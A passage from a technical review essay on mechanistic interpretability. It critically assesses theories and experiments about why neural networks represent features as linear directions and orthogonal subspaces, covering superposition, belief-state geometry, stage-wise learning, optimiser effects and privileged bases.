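Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)².

The first sum shrinks as the model represents more features at full length. The second measures interference, the false signal that one feature adds to the reading of another, and is zero only if the directions are orthogonal. This linear model does best when it represents the m most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the others.

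The ReLU makes it worthwhile for features to share a dimension, because it erases negative interference. Suppose a model has only one dimension for two equally important features, each present with probability p = 1 − S. The model could give the dimension to one feature and always guess the average for the other, with an expected squared error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it could point the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). The input (1, 0) gives h = 1 and Wᵀh = (1, −1), which the ReLU turns back into (1, 0). Errors arise only when both features are present and partly cancel, so the expected error is p²/3. Sharing is better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, it cuts the error from about 0.031 to 0.003.

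Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in trained models that had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. When the features were always present, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

No two of the five directions in a pentagon are close to orthogonal, because they have to fit in two dimensions. Neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.31 and the others have a cosine of −0.81. The number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a small fixed limit grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network with hundreds of dimensions can keep every pair nearly orthogonal and interference low. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, distinguishes three regimes by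 the number r of features that the trained model represents. If r is at most m, the directions can be exactly orthogonal. If r is between m and n, the directions overlap and some features are still missing. If r = n, the model represents all n features.

The toy model explains well how a shortage of dimensions spreads directions apart, but it provides little evidence about whether features become directions. The formula h = Wx gives every feature a direction before training starts, so training could not have produced a ring or scattered code. The features are also independent random numbers, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over to real networks.

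### How many features fit

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) calculated the limits of such storage in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They separate two claims that others often treat as one. Linear representation is the claim that h follows the additive formula of Elhage and colleagues, h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is a feature's strength and aᵢ is its representation vector. Linear accessibility is the claim that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within a small error ε of zᵢ.

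Suppose there are m features, at most k of which are present at once. Ignoring constant factors, the number of dimensions required is as follows.

| How the network reads the features | Dimensions |
|---|---|
| Any method, including nonlinear ones | k log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes only | k² log m is enough, and at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary |

Either way, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. The proof for linear probes uses random directions and needs about 4k² ln(m)/ε² dimensions for m features, with k present at once and an error below ε. For a million features, with ten present at once and an error below 0.5, that is about 22,000 dimensions. Increasing the total to a trillion features would only double this number, but having twenty of the million present at once would quadruple it. This many dimensions is enough to read every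 possible combination of features accurately, and fewer could be enough if occasional errors are acceptable.

The table poses a problem for the wiring argument. When many features are present at once, nonlinear reading needs far fewer dimensions than linear reading, so a shortage of dimensions can favour features that a linear probe cannot recover. In the argument's favour, Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and an increasing activation function to a probe, as in a neuron, reduces the number of dimensions needed by at most a constant factor. They leave open how far a two-layer reader could reduce it.

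Readable features need not be orthogonal either. Let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (0.6, 0.8), 53 degrees away. The probe vectors (1, −0.75) for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy" still separate them perfectly. An activation with two units of "cat" and one of "happy" is (2.6, 0.8), and the probes return 2 and 1. Each probe vector only needs to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features. Garg and colleagues show that the representation vectors must also be nearly orthogonal to each other if all the probe and representation vectors have lengths close to one. Without this constraint on length, the representation vectors can all point in almost the same direction.

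*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives some reason to think that features are not arbitrary. If they occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. This result assumes a representation that is already linear and sparse, so it does not explain why a network would have one.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

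Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, claim that the architecture forces features to be directions. They assume that layers add their outputs to the residual stream, that attention heads read the stream through linear maps, that a linear unembedding computes the token scores from it, and that the network uses the same weights at every position. Standard transformers fit this description fairly well.

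The theorem concerns what they call communicable features. Let h(c) be the activation in context c, f(c) the value of a feature there, and W the matrix through which a head or the unembedding reads. The feature is communicable if different contexts can share a value and if some vector φ satisfies

φ · W h(c) = g(f(c))

for every context, where g turns the feature's value into a number. The theorem concludes that the information relevant to f lies in one subspace, the same in every context. The proof has three steps:

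1. Let w = Wᵀφ. Then w · h(c) = g(f(c)) for every context.
2. If two contexts share a value of f, their activations have the same dot product with w, so they can differ only at right angles to w.
3. Split each activation into a part that carries this reading and a remainder at right angles to w. The parts that carry the reading span the subspace.

The definition of a communicable feature already contains most of the theorem's conclusion. A feature is communicable only if a fixed direction w reveals it in every context, and the proof adds only a name for that direction. A feature that only an MLP layer can decode is not communicable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

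The third step also has a gap, because the split is not unique, although Saurez and colleagues state that it is. If w = (1, 0) and h = (3, 2), the part that carries the reading could be (3, 0) or (3, 5). Both have a dot product of 3 with w, as h does, so both leave a remainder at right angles to w. The subspace is the line through w if we always choose the part along w, but other choices can make it fill the whole space.

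The theorem also doesn't rule out curved features. For example, the seven days of the week could be represented as equally spaced points on a ring. Projecting these points onto a line in the same plane, at a suitable angle, gives seven different values. The day is therefore communicable and has a subspace under the theorem, even though the days lie on a ring.

Saurez and colleagues' second argument is based on vocabulary size. With about 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, the unembedding vectors cannot all be orthogonal, so a model does better to build them from shared features, such as a "mammal" direction for both "cat" and "dog". The argument is plausible, but the proof compares shared features with only one alternative, a separate direction for every token.

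### Replacing the linear readout

The experiments support the case more strongly than the theorem does. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer, with an MLP in place of its linear unembedding, on division modulo 97, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at 97. They also trained a linear probe on the same activations without letting it affect the network. The MLP reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, and the probe reached about 20%. Networks trained on such arithmetic often arrange the numbers in a circle, but in this one the numbers were scattered. With other random starting weights, some networks formed the circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too.

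A nonlinear readout therefore permits arrangements that a linear probe largely misses, although the probe's 20% accuracy is still well above the 1% expected from guessing. The experiment shows less about linear readouts, because Saurez and colleagues report no matching runs with an ordinary unembedding. A linear probe would have succeeded in any such run that reached 95% accuracy, since the unembedding is itself a linear probe. The readable structure was a circle, so the result supports a preference for subspaces that a linear map can read, which is a weaker claim than a preference for single directions.

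Saurez and colleagues also predict that a word's own activation points along the direction of its feature. The activation for "France", for example, should line up with the one for "the country of the Eiffel Tower". In the language model LLaMA3-8B, they counted the heads in which a class name was closer to prompts of its own class than to prompts of other classes. Their text gives a range of 89.6–98.6% of heads, but the percentages for the four datasets run from 86.0% for cartoon characters to 97.6% for animals. Both ranges are high, but the count requires only that the right class be closer than the wrong ones, which is a weaker condition than the nearly parallel vectors the theory predicts.

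Classification is a harder test. Saurez and colleagues sorted prompts by projecting them onto the directions of the class names, and reported the accuracy of the best head for each task. In LLaMA3-8B this was 84% for six classes of animal and 52% for six emotions, compared with 17% for guessing. In GPT-2 Small it was only 25% and 17%. GPT-2 Small did have information about the emotions, since scoring the class names by the probabilities it assigned to them gave 50%. It also has the same linear wiring, so the wiring alone does not guarantee that a word supplies the direction of its feature.

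### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the cause in the training objective and the optimiser. In their model of language, a set of yes-or-no concepts determines the next word, and the context settles some of these concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

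The first result of Jiang and colleagues relies on the softmax relation that Park and colleagues used. Under this relation, the dot product of the final activation with the vector from "king" to "queen" equals the logarithm of the odds of "queen" over "king". The same holds for "man" and "woman". If gender is independent of all other concepts and the network has learned the probabilities correctly, the two logarithms are equal in every context that leaves gender open. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the difference between the two word-pair vectors is orthogonal to the activations of all these contexts. The pairs therefore share a direction, apart from components orthogonal to those activations. Jiang and colleagues admit that real concepts are rarely so independent, and turn to gradient descent to avoid this assumption.

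Some contexts settle gender and make one word of each pair impossible. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always reduce the loss by pushing the scores further apart. Let Δ be the vector from the male to the female word of a pair, and let w₁ and w₀ be the activations for a context that settles gender as female and one that settles it as male. In simplified form, the loss for this pair is

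exp(−Δ · w₁) + exp(Δ · w₀).

If w₁ = (1, 0) and w₀ = (0, 1), gradient descent keeps raising the first coordinate of Δ and lowering the second, ever more slowly but without limit. The direction of Δ therefore approaches (1, −1) wherever Δ started. The same happens to every other pair, so all the pairs end up parallel. The loss doesn't require this, since many other directions would also bring it arbitrarily close to zero, so this is an inductive bias of the optimiser in the strict sense.

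The theorem covers only training in which the contexts are fixed. Another theorem covers training contexts and words together, and shows that they also align with each other if their vectors start out orthogonal and equally long. Simulations suggest that the result does not depend on these restrictions. With three to seven concepts in randomly generated dependency patterns, the vectors for the same concept had average cosines between 0.97 and 1.00. Training with Adam, a more elaborate optimiser, produced a similar pattern. In LLaMA-2, contexts and words aligned better for matching concepts than for different ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

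Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". Their simulations partly support this, because the model had no attention, MLP layers or residual stream, only an adjustable vector for each context and each word. But it still scored words by dot products and passed the scores through a softmax, and both theorems rely on this linear readout. The modular division experiment removed the linear readout, so it does not contradict the theorems. On the evidence of these two papers, the linear readout matters a good deal, while attention heads and the residual stream are not necessary for linear structure.

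These proofs, like the one by Park and colleagues, cover only the last layer, as Lee and colleagues stress. In the middle of the network, activations usually go next to an MLP or an attention head, and no softmax over words acts on them directly.

### Whether the residual stream extends the argument

In the note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt argues that the residual stream does not carry linear structure back from the last layer to the earlier ones, even though every layer adds to the same vector. Each layer computes its contribution from the current stream, so a change at one layer alters what all later layers add.

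The problem appears even in a one-dimensional stream. Suppose a layer adds ReLU(h − 2) to the stream. If h = 1, the layer adds nothing and the result is 1. If a researcher first adds 3 to h, the layer receives 4 and adds 2, so the result is 6 instead of the 4 expected from simple addition. In a real transformer, the rescaling step before each layer and the attention to other tokens distort the change further.

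Hewitt also points out that a network without a residual stream is "linear" in the same sense, because its last activation is a sum of all layer outputs with weight one on the latest and zero on the others. Each MLP layer does begin with a linear map, but the rest of the layer can approximate very complicated functions, so the linear first step places little restriction on what the layer can extract.

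This is a strong objection to any proof that relies on addition alone, but it does not rule out a bias. Hewitt suggests that residual connections may make it easier to learn functions in which additive changes pass through later layers fairly intact. That would be a tendency of training, to be measured in trained networks. Hewitt recommends judging steering vectors and similar methods by their results rather than by appeal to the architecture.

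### A grammar built by hand

Linear storage is sufficient for at least one demanding task. Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it predicts the next word in an artificial language. The language's rules build sentences from phrases and phrases from words, through a fixed number of levels, d. The network has d transformer blocks, followed by 5d + 7 further feedforward layers.

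Each block works out one more level of the sentence. Its attention heads gather the parts of a phrase, and its MLP layer looks up which rule combines them and writes the result to the stream. The stream has c × d dimensions, where c is the number of possible tree shapes and d is the number of levels. Each shape has its own group of d coordinates, one per level. The number of layers grows with the depth of the grammar, although sentence length can grow exponentially with that depth.

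Nandakumar and colleagues present this construction as support for the linear representation hypothesis. It proves that a transformer can keep grammatical information in low-dimensional subspaces and predict well, but it provides no evidence that training tends to produce such subspaces. The construction stores information about each level in separate orthogonal coordinates, without superposition, and its heads attend by position alone. The lookup step would also work with other codes, because it requires only that different phrases produce different inputs. Experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li address what training produces more directly. They trained transformers on artificial grammars with sentences of up to 729 tokens, and linear probes could recover the phrase types from the final layers. Nandakumar and colleagues consider it an open problem how training arrives at such a layout and combines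 it with superposition.

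## The case that networks split the world into orthogonal subspaces

The hand-built grammar network keeps each level of a sentence in separate coordinates by design. Shai and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces a similar separation. Their Factored World Hypothesis is that transformers tend to break the process behind their data into parts and represent each part in its own low-dimensional subspace, orthogonal to the others, even when a representation with more dimensions would predict better. The hypothesis builds on an account, from the study of hidden Markov models, of what a network has to keep track of in order to predict.

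### Beliefs about hidden states

A hidden Markov model (HMM) moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. A reader of the tokens can't see the states but can work out how likely each one is. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Call its states "zero", "one" and "random", after the token that comes next. A reader with no information gives each state a probability of 1/3, and then updates:

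1. The first token is 1. The state "one" always emits a 1 and "random" does so half the time, so the process was in "one" with probability 2/3 and in "random" with probability 1/3. It has since moved on, so it is now in "random" with probability 2/3 and in "zero" with probability 1/3.
2. The next token is also 1. The state "zero" never emits a 1, so the process was in "random" and is now in "zero". From here on, the reader always knows the state.

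In general, let T(x) be a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits token x and moves to state j. If the row vector η lists the current beliefs, the beliefs after token x are

η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Any two determine the third, so the belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The process above can reach seven points. Another three-state process, called Mess3, can reach infinitely many, and they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

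In 2024 Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from its 64-dimensional residual stream. The regression found a plane in which the activations formed nearly the same fractal as the beliefs. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. It disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, so the regression did not produce the fractal just because its targets had that shape.

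Another experiment used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the process's state, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31), although the network was trained only to predict the next token. The regression found this geometry only in the activations of all layers together, not in any single layer.

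The three-bit task does not require a linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves it perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training therefore reached a linear solution even though at least one other would have worked.

*The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition* (Ray, Riechers and Shai, 2026) studied data from a mixture of sources, as in a web corpus that mixes instruction manuals with forum posts. Each training sequence came from one of two Mess3 processes, with no label identifying which. The correct belief covers six states and so has five dimensions. It consists of two triangles, each scaled by the probability that its process is active, so a triangle shrinks to a point as the evidence rules its process out. A linear map recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.985 from the trained network and about 0.45 from an untrained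 one. Here too, the network could instead have stored the probability of each source separately from the beliefs within each source, which takes the same number of dimensions.

### Joint and factored beliefs

Now suppose two three-state processes run side by side. They have 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of states, and a joint belief assigns a probability to each. Since the nine probabilities add up to 1, the joint belief varies in 9 − 1 = 8 dimensions. A factored belief has a separate list of three probabilities for each process, with two free numbers per list, so it varies in 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions. The same counting gives the 242 joint dimensions and 10 factored dimensions for five processes. Each additional process roughly triples the joint count but adds only two to the factored count.

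Four numbers are enough if the processes are independent given the tokens so far. If the beliefs about the first process are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and those about the second are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the probability that both are in their first state is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the other eight entries of the table are calculated the same way. Shai and colleagues prove that a table with this product form keeps it as more tokens arrive if each matrix T(x) is a product of one matrix per process. One process may influence another, as long as the token carries enough information to update each of them separately.

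Such tables have only four free numbers, but a network that stored all nine entries would still spread them over eight dimensions, because product tables lie on a curved surface. For instance, if one table assigns probability 1 to both processes being in their first state and another assigns probability 1 to both being in their second, the average of the two is not a product table. Principal component analysis can therefore distinguish a network that stores the joint table from one that stores the beliefs about each process separately. Linear probes can't, because adding up the rows or columns of a joint table gives the beliefs about each process, and since addition is linear, a probe can recover those beliefs from either form.

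### Five processes in one stream of tokens

The main experiment combined three Mess3 processes, which each emit one of three symbols, with two Bloch Walks, which each emit one of four. A Bloch Walk has no finite list of hidden states, but a vector with two free numbers serves as the belief, and its possible values lie in a disc. The symbols form 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, and a start-of-sequence token brings the vocabulary to 433. The main model was a GPT-2-style transformer with four layers, three heads per layer, a 120-dimensional residual stream and 480 neurons in each MLP layer. Shai and colleagues trained it with the Adam optimiser on sequences of eight tokens, and got similar results with sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

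Before training, explaining 95% of the variance in the activations took about 100 dimensions. This number fell below 10 early in training, then rose and settled at 11, close to the 10 of the factored form and far below the 135 of the joint form. Linear regression recovered the beliefs about all five processes. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they still overlapped somewhat even as the main directions of different processes moved toward right angles. Most of the excess over 10 came from the Bloch Walks, which each used four dimensions instead of the two that the theory predicts. In a variant where each process depended on the output of those before it, the effective dimension fell to 10.

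The separation was already present in the token embedding, the table of vectors that the model looks up before any attention or MLP layer. After training, this table had only about 12 directions of appreciable size. The symbols account for this number. Three processes had three symbols each, which need two dimensions, and two processes had four symbols each, which need three, giving 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12. Different directions sorted the tokens by the symbols of different processes. This structure was not visible before training. The table's entries can take any values, so the architecture of later layers could have shaped them only through gradients during training.

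Shai and colleagues took their measurements at the output of the last layer, just before the unembedding, and the low dimension they found there is less surprising than the gap between 11 and 135 suggests. When the processes are independent, the probability of a token is the product of five symbol probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms, one per symbol. The correct scores for all 432 tokens therefore vary in at most 12 dimensions, by the same count as for the embedding. Since the unembedding is linear, a network that predicts perfectly can use many more dimensions here only if the unembedding ignores the extra ones. With independent processes, the linear readout nearly forces a low dimension, regardless of the network's other inductive biases.

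### The noise test

Noise removes this advantage of the factored form, so the claim of a bias depends mainly on the runs with noise. For example, suppose a token names two hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, but 20% of the time one of the four possible tokens, chosen at random, replaces it. Given the token 00, the bits are 00 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.85, and each of the other three combinations has probability 0.05. Each bit is therefore 0 with probability 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9. A factored representation keeps only these two probabilities and has to multiply them, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for 00 instead of the correct 0.85.

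| Bits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct belief | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Factored belief | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The factored belief gives 11 only a fifth of its true probability. If the first bit is 1, the token must have been noise, so the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A factored representation cannot record this connection, so it still gives the second bit a 90% chance of being 0. Overall, the factored belief loses little information, keeping 1.06 of the about 1.15 bits that the token carries about the hidden bits.

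Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the five processes at eight noise levels from 0% to 50%. At every level, the effective dimension fell to about 10 within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, it stayed close to 10. With 10% or more, the networks gradually used more dimensions and predicted better. Even at 50% noise, the variance was spread more like the factored form than the joint one.

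Shai and colleagues call this "a genuine inductive bias of the architecture". The networks could represent at least some of the connections between processes, since they later did so, and doing so lowered the loss. They still reached the factored form first and stayed near it for a while. This is good evidence of a bias in the order of learning. It is weaker evidence about where the bias comes from, since every model in the noise test was a transformer trained with the same optimiser. The measurements were also dimension counts and the spread of variance, which give little evidence about whether the early subspaces were orthogonal. Shai and colleagues' 2026 abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) describes the gradual expansion under noise but no longer mentions an inductive bias.

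### Recurrent networks, and the distance to real text

The recurrent networks that Shai and colleagues trained on the five independent processes read one token at a time and carry a single vector forward. A plain recurrent network (RNN) with 32 dimensions behaved much like the transformer, with about 95% of the variance in 10 dimensions. An RNN with 64 dimensions needed about 16 to reach the same share. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which has gates that control what it keeps, needed more than 10 even at a width of 32. Neither width was large enough to hold the joint form, so these runs can't show whether a network with room for both forms would learn the factored one. An RNN with 256 dimensions had room for the joint form, and its representation was still much closer to the factored prediction.

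Shai and colleagues leave open whether transformers factor more sharply because of an architectural bias or because of how training proceeds. But the architecture does affect how a network computes its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) were able to predict the geometry of intermediate representations by adjusting the equations for optimal prediction to fit what attention can compute.

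All these networks are tiny by current standards, and the experimenters built their data from separate parts. Shai and colleagues find it plausible that the hypothesis extends to frontier models, because a joint representation there would need vastly more dimensions than any residual stream has. But that shortage of dimensions could force a model to factor, so finding factored representations in a frontier model would not by itself show a bias toward them.

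*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to real language. While the language model Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on this text alone. A linear regression on the transformer's activations predicted an ideal reader's beliefs about which direction was active with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader.

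Most of this score does not depend on learning how the hidden state moves. A control model, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The two models differed more clearly in how they arranged the eight states. In one layer of the first model, a ring in the correct order explained 38% of the variance among the states' average activations and fitted better than any of the 2,519 other possible orders. In the control models, the correct order fitted no better than a typical one. The experiment supports the idea that transformers track beliefs in natural-looking text, but it can't show whether a network would represent several hidden variables in separate subspaces, because the text contained only one.

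### Stage-wise learning as a rival explanation

A network may use few dimensions early in training for a reason that has nothing to do with parts. Gradient descent often learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, analysed this in a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinearity, y = W₂W₁x. They split the correlations between inputs and outputs into independent components. Each component links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, with a strength s. If u is the strength that the network has learned so far, then

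τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is larger when the learning rate is smaller. When u is close to zero it grows slowly, then it shoots up and levels off at s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Suppose two components have strengths 3 and 1, and both start at u = 0.001. At time 2.1τ, the stronger one has reached 99% of its final value and the weaker one 6%, so for a while the network is effectively one-dimensional, although it ends up using two dimensions. If both start at 0.5 instead, the weaker one is already at 89% when the stronger one reaches 99%, so there is hardly a one-dimensional stage.

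Saxe and colleagues also found that training pushes different components toward orthogonal directions in the hidden layer, because the quantity it minimises penalises overlap between them, much like the interference term in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network without attention, a softmax or even a nonlinearity can therefore show both signs of factoring: a small number of dimensions early in training and orthogonal directions for different components.

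This can explain the noise test only if the components that involve a single process are stronger than those that connect several, as they are in simple cases. In the earlier example of two bits, suppose each bit is written as +1 or −1 and keeps its value from one step to the next with probability 0.75. The correlation between a bit and its next value is then 0.5. The product of the two bits, which records whether they agree, has a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with its next value. If 20% of tokens are random, two successive tokens are both genuine 64% of the time, which reduces the correlations in the tokens to 0.32 for each bit and 0.16 for their product.

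A linear network that predicts each token from the one before would need about twice as long to learn the product as to learn the bits. With more processes, the components that connect many of them become weaker still. A network that learns in stages would therefore learn the factored part first and the connections later, which is the order Shai and colleagues observed. This calculation can't be used to predict how many dimensions a transformer will use, because a transformer is nonlinear and passes its scores through a softmax.

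Similar stages occur beyond two-matrix networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a common account for fully connected, convolutional and attention-based networks. Training moves from one saddle to the next, where a saddle is a point at which the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall. At each saddle, the network behaves like one with fewer neurons, filters or attention heads. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) proves a related result for deep networks that start from small weights. Along the best route away from the starting point, the largest singular value of the weights in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^¼ times any other, so it is at least twice as large in layer 16.

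*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that transformers trained on language first learn relations among few tokens and only later relations among many. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, warns that such findings may reflect the data as much as how networks learn. Networks might learn frequent patterns first, and the frequent patterns in nature might happen to be simple.

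The fall from 100 dimensions to fewer than 10 can fit a theory in which networks add dimensions. Effective dimension depends on each direction's share of the variance, so it can fall when one component grows, even if the others don't shrink. Suppose that random starting weights spread the activations over 100 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and that training then adds one direction with a variance of 2,000. This direction accounts for 2,000/2,100, or 95%, of the total variance, so the effective dimension is about 1 even though the other 100 dimensions are unchanged.

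Ray and colleagues found that low-dimensional belief geometry emerges most cleanly when the starting weights are small, which is also when the theory predicts clear stages. This gives some further support to the rival explanation, because an effect that depended on the architecture alone should be less sensitive to the size of the starting weights.

The rival explanation may not apply to the five-process models, because they used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, while most of the theory assumes plain gradient descent. However, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows the rank of a six-layer linear network rising in sharp steps under different optimisers, so the stages may not be specific to one optimiser. Another difficulty is that the strongest components in a dataset need not coincide with its separate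 processes, although they do in the example of the two bits.

The optimiser can change the outcome even when the data and architecture stay the same. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that all the update's components have equal size. In theory, a simplified version of Muon learns all components at the same speed, so learning no longer happens in stages. They tested this version on a task in which seven input formats and seven output formats shared one hidden layer. The same four-item mapping applied to every pair of formats, but training covered only some of the pairs.

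Plain gradient descent produced a hidden layer of rank about 4, the dimension of the underlying task, and the network also handled pairs it had never seen. With the simplified Muon, the network fitted the training pairs equally well, but its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank and it failed on most new pairs. The layers were linear, which makes the network simpler than a language model, but the result is direct evidence that a low-dimensional shared representation can depend on the optimiser.

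Stage-wise learning is itself an inductive bias, since the data does not dictate it, so the noise test remains evidence of a bias even if the rival explanation is correct. But the test does not show that the bias comes from the transformer architecture. Retraining the five-process models with Muon, or from larger starting weights, would help settle this. If the early stage at 10 dimensions disappeared, the bias would be mostly due to the optimiser and the starting weights. This matters in practice because, as Dragutinović and colleagues note, developers have begun to train large models such as DeepSeek-V4 with Muon, and factoring seen under Adam might not carry over to them.

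## The case that activation functions and optimisers favour particular axes

The experiment with Muon concerned how many dimensions a network uses. An optimiser can also affect how features line up with the coordinate axes. Each entry of an activation has its own axis, and in an MLP layer each axis is a neuron. If every feature had its own axis, researchers could study a network by reading one neuron or coordinate at a time. Otherwise, they need probes, SAEs or another method that can find directions at any angle.

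### The rotation argument

The components of a transformer read the residual stream and write to it through matrices, so we can rotate the stream and rotate all these matrices to match. Let an activation be h = (3, 4), and let a neuron read it with the weights w = (1, 0), so that h · w = 3. A rotation by 90 degrees turns h into (−4, 3) and w into (0, 1), and the dot product is still 3. Every other component also receives the same input, so the rotated network computes the same function, although what lay along the first axis now lies along the second. We therefore can't infer from the function alone that features should lie along the axes of the stream.

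The normalisation step before each layer adds conditions. A common version, RMSNorm, turns each coordinate hᵢ into

α hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d),

where α is a learned scale. The square root depends only on the length of h, which a rotation preserves but a stretch can change. With normalisation, the argument therefore covers rotations and not every invertible change of coordinates. It also requires one α for all coordinates. Many models learn a separate scale for each coordinate, and LayerNorm, an older version, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). An engineer can fold both operations into the neighbouring matrices of a finished network, so a rotated copy that computes the same function still exists. During training, though, separate scales give each axis a weight of its own.

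The argument fails inside an MLP layer because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the result depends on the choice of axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) say in *Softmax Linear Units* that such a layer has a privileged basis. They think this makes it plausible that features will line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron.

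### Outlier coordinates and the Adam optimiser

Real residual streams do not match the rotation argument's prediction. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In a stream with d dimensions, a feature in a random direction contributes only about 1/√d of its length to each coordinate, so even a strong feature should not produce such outliers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, where that share is about 3%. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in magnitude for at least one token in a batch of about 131,000.

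To avoid relying on an arbitrary threshold, they also measured kurtosis. If μ is the average entry of an activation,

kurtosis = average of (hᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (hᵢ − μ)²)².

The fourth power gives most of the weight to the largest entries. For example, a vector with 99 entries of 1 or −1 and a single entry of 10 has a kurtosis of about 25. Features in random directions add up to entries that follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A kurtosis of 3 does not rule out special axes, since a stream with special axes could also have this value if the strengths of its features followed a bell curve.

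Elhage, Lasenby and Olah then ruled out two explanations. The first was LayerNorm. They replaced it with a single-scale RMSNorm, and the new model performed equally well and had outliers at least as extreme. The second was numerical precision. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so it might help a network to keep large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the finished model barely changed its loss.

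Precision could still have mattered during training, so two more models were trained with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation at every point where a layer read or wrote. Both predicted text as well as the original, and the kurtosis of both streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared after rotating the activations into the coordinates that the layers used. They almost disappeared in the other model, where no two layers shared coordinates. The outliers therefore seem to come from many layers training in the same coordinates, and the model does not need them to predict well.

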